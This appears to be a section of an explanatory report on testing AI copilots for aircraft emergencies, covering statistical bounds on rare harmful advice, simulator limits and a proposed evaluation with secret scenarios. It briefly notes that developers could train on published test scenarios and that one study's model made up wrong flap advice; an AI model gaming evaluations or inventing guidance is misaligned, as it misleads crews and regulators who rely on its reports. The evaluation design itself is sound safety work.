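A trial with 24 pilots could reveal a large benefit, but it is nearly useless for ruling out rare harm. Suppose an assistant gave no harmful advice in 24 independent trials. If the true probability of harmful advice is *p*, the chance of 24 clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁴. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

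(1 − *p*)²⁴ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117.

Twenty-four clean trials are therefore still compatible with harmful advice in nearly 12 percent of emergencies, or about one in nine.

For larger numbers, there is a shortcut called the rule of three. After *n* clean trials, the upper bound is approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, the researchers would need about 300,000 clean trials, which would take 82 years at ten a day. If one trial produced harmful advice, they would need about 474,000 in total to reach the same bound.

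Error rates as low as one in 100,000 matter under aviation's safety targets. If an emergency occurs once in 10,000 flight hours, and the copilot gives advice that would destroy the aircraft in one of every 100,000 such emergencies, the result is one catastrophe per billion flight hours, which is the regulators' limit for large aeroplanes.

The rule also applies to flight hours. *US Air Force tests AI-powered pilot assistant aboard military aircraft* (News, 2026) reports that Murdock, an assistant from the Californian company Beacon AI, logged 20 hours on five flights in August and September 2026. It flew on three operational KC-46A tankers, where working crews are likely to find practical problems that would not show up on a test aircraft. The article mentions no comparison with unassisted crews. Even if Murdock made no harmful error in those 20 hours, the upper bound on its rate of harmful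 errors would be 3/20 per hour, or about one every seven hours.

All these figures assume independent trials, but 24 pilots in two scenarios do not provide 24 independent tests of the software. If the advice depends mainly on the failure, having 12 pilots fly the same failure repeats almost the same test 12 times. In the extreme case, the assistant always gives harmful advice for some kinds of failure and never for others. If neither scenario produced harmful advice, the upper bound would then be 1 − 0.05^(1/2), so as many as 78 percent of the kinds of failure could still produce it. Only adding scenarios, not pilots, would lower that bound.

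Developers can set a tighter bound on the risk by measuring separately how often the software gives harmful advice and how often pilots follow it. They can run the software through thousands of emergencies without a pilot, as Yuan and colleagues did on a smaller scale. If 3,000 different emergencies produced no harmful advice, the upper bound on its rate would be one in 1,000. If pilots followed one in ten pieces of harmful advice, they would act on it in at most about one emergency in 10,000. That is still ten times the target, but far lower than a trial with 24 pilots could establish alone. The estimate also assumes that the 3,000 emergencies are a fair sample of the ones crews will meet.

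To measure how often pilots follow harmful advice, the researchers have to give them some on purpose, because a good copilot would make no mistakes in most trials.

### What a simulator adds and what it assumes

A simulator can give every pilot the same failure at the same height and speed, including failures that would kill a real crew, and researchers can stop and replay it. Stanford's simulator moves along and rotates about all three axes, and it has a curved display and controls that vibrate and resist the pilot's hands. The Telluride experiment used Microsoft Flight Simulator with controls on a desk. Arnold and colleagues allowed pilots a second attempt at one scenario, partly because the pilots could feel so little of the aircraft's movement.

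Even with better motion, the simulator's programmers have to decide how the aircraft will behave after each failure, and they have little data on badly damaged aircraft. They may also rely on the same engineering assumptions as the people who wrote the checklists. In such a simulator, a failed pump produces the expected alert and loss of pressure. An AI copilot could diagnose every such fault and still do badly when a damaged wire produces an alert that makes no sense.

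Pilots also know that nobody will die in a simulator, and they expect a failure during the test, whereas airline pilots may go for years without a serious one. Casner and colleagues found that surprise made even familiar emergencies harder for the pilots they tested. Researchers can restore some of the surprise by mixing in ordinary flights, so that perhaps only two flights in six contain a failure and the pilots don't know which. This triples the simulator time per failure, which may be why few trials do it.

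The Learjet flights had real noise and movement, sunlight on the iPad screen, and the small risks of any flight. The failures in the air must have been mild or imitated, because no sensible safety plan would let students disable the flight controls. The simulator flights could include severe failures, but not real flying conditions.

Developers can compare the simulator with real flight by having pilots fly the same mild scenario in both. If the assistant saves 30 seconds in the simulator and 28 in the aircraft, the simulator is probably a good guide for that kind of task. If it saves no time in the aircraft, the developers should find out why before they rely on the simulator for more severe failures. Even close agreement on a mild failure would be only modest evidence about a severe one, because fear and physical stress could change how pilots use the assistant.

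### A proposed test for unanticipated situations

No laboratory or regulator appears to have published a complete test of how an AI copilot performs with a crew when no procedure fits. The design below is a proposal. Existing studies have used some of its parts, but not all of them together.

Independent pilots and engineers would write 40 scenarios and keep them secret from the copilot's developers. In 20 of them, no procedure in the aircraft's documents would apply. The other 20 would look similar but have a suitable checklist, so the test would also catch needless refusals.

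Well-known accidents would make poor scenarios. A language model has probably learned about the Hudson ditching in training, so it could recommend the river without working anything out. Each round of testing would also need new scenarios, because developers could train on the old ones. Yuan and colleagues plan to release their tasks, code and records of the models' runs, which will let other researchers check their results. But anyone who wants to test a future model on unpublished scenarios will have to write new ones.

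Some of the scenarios would combine faults. An aircraft with 40 possible single failures has 780 possible pairs and 9,880 possible sets of three, so nobody can test them all. The writers should favour combinations with a common cause, such as damage to one part of a wing, and combinations whose checklists contradict each other. Unrelated faults are less likely to occur together and may be easy to handle one at a time.

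In other scenarios, the researchers would tamper with the documents. They could remove the page the crew needs, or load an outdated handbook alongside the current one, with a different landing speed in each. The copilot should report the missing page or the conflict. If it chooses one speed without mentioning the other, it fails the scenario even if that speed happens to be right, because the crew had no chance to check.

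In a few scenarios, the researchers would replace the copilot's advice with wrong advice. The crew must be able to find the error from the instruments or the handbook, or else the test measures only luck. Half the crews should receive the wrong advice early in the session and half near the end, after the copilot has been right several times. A difference between the two groups would indicate how much a run of good advice reduces a crew's vigilance. The researchers should run this test in a simulator and explain the deception afterwards.

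If each of 24 crews received one piece of wrong advice and six followed it, the best estimate of the acceptance rate would be 25 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 10 to 47 percent. This estimate would be imprecise, but good enough to reject a developer's claim that crews catch nearly every mistake.

For every scenario, an examiner would record whether the copilot reported that it had no procedure, how long that took, and what it offered instead. The examiner would also time how long the crew kept searching for a checklist after that message. Other crews would fly the same scenarios without the copilot, because a copilot that takes 40 seconds to report that it has no procedure may leave a crew worse off than if they had never asked.

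Existing studies come closest to these parts in the following ways:

| Part of the test | Closest existing example | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Failures withheld from developers | Yuan and colleagues tested models that other organisations had built | Every task had a handbook procedure |
| Combined faults | Cascading failures in Stanford's simulator | Published results |
| Missing or contradictory documents | Yuan and colleagues gave the models no handbook text | A score for reporting the gap, and any conflict between documents |
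| Deliberately wrong advice | Pritchett's false drive-shaft display and the false engine fire message | A language model that can argue for its answer |
| Admitting that no procedure applies | The refusal that PilotGPT's vendor published | More than one case, and a crew |

Zhang and colleagues came close to the fourth part, planned errors, when they left traffic out of the software that recommended Hanover. Arnold and colleagues came close by accident, when their baseline model made up wrong advice about the flaps. If they had planned the error, they could have given every pilot in that group the same wrong advice and counted how many followed it.

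The full test would need 60 crews, or 120 pilots, if three crews flew each of the 40 scenarios with the copilot, three flew it without, and each crew flew four scenarios. That is nearly four times as many as Zhang and colleagues recruited. The developers could reduce the cost by first running all 40 scenarios without pilots and correcting obvious failures, but the scenario writers would then have to replace any scenario the developers had seen.

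A perfect result would justify only a modest claim. If the copilot gave no harmful advice in any of the 20 scenarios without a procedure, the upper bound on its rate of harmful advice would still be about 14 percent, and that bound would apply only to the kinds of situations the scenario writers had imagined. A bad result would be easier to act on. If the copilot confidently offered the wrong checklist in even one secret scenario, the developer would have a specific fault to correct, and the regulator would have a reason to restrict what the copilot may advise.
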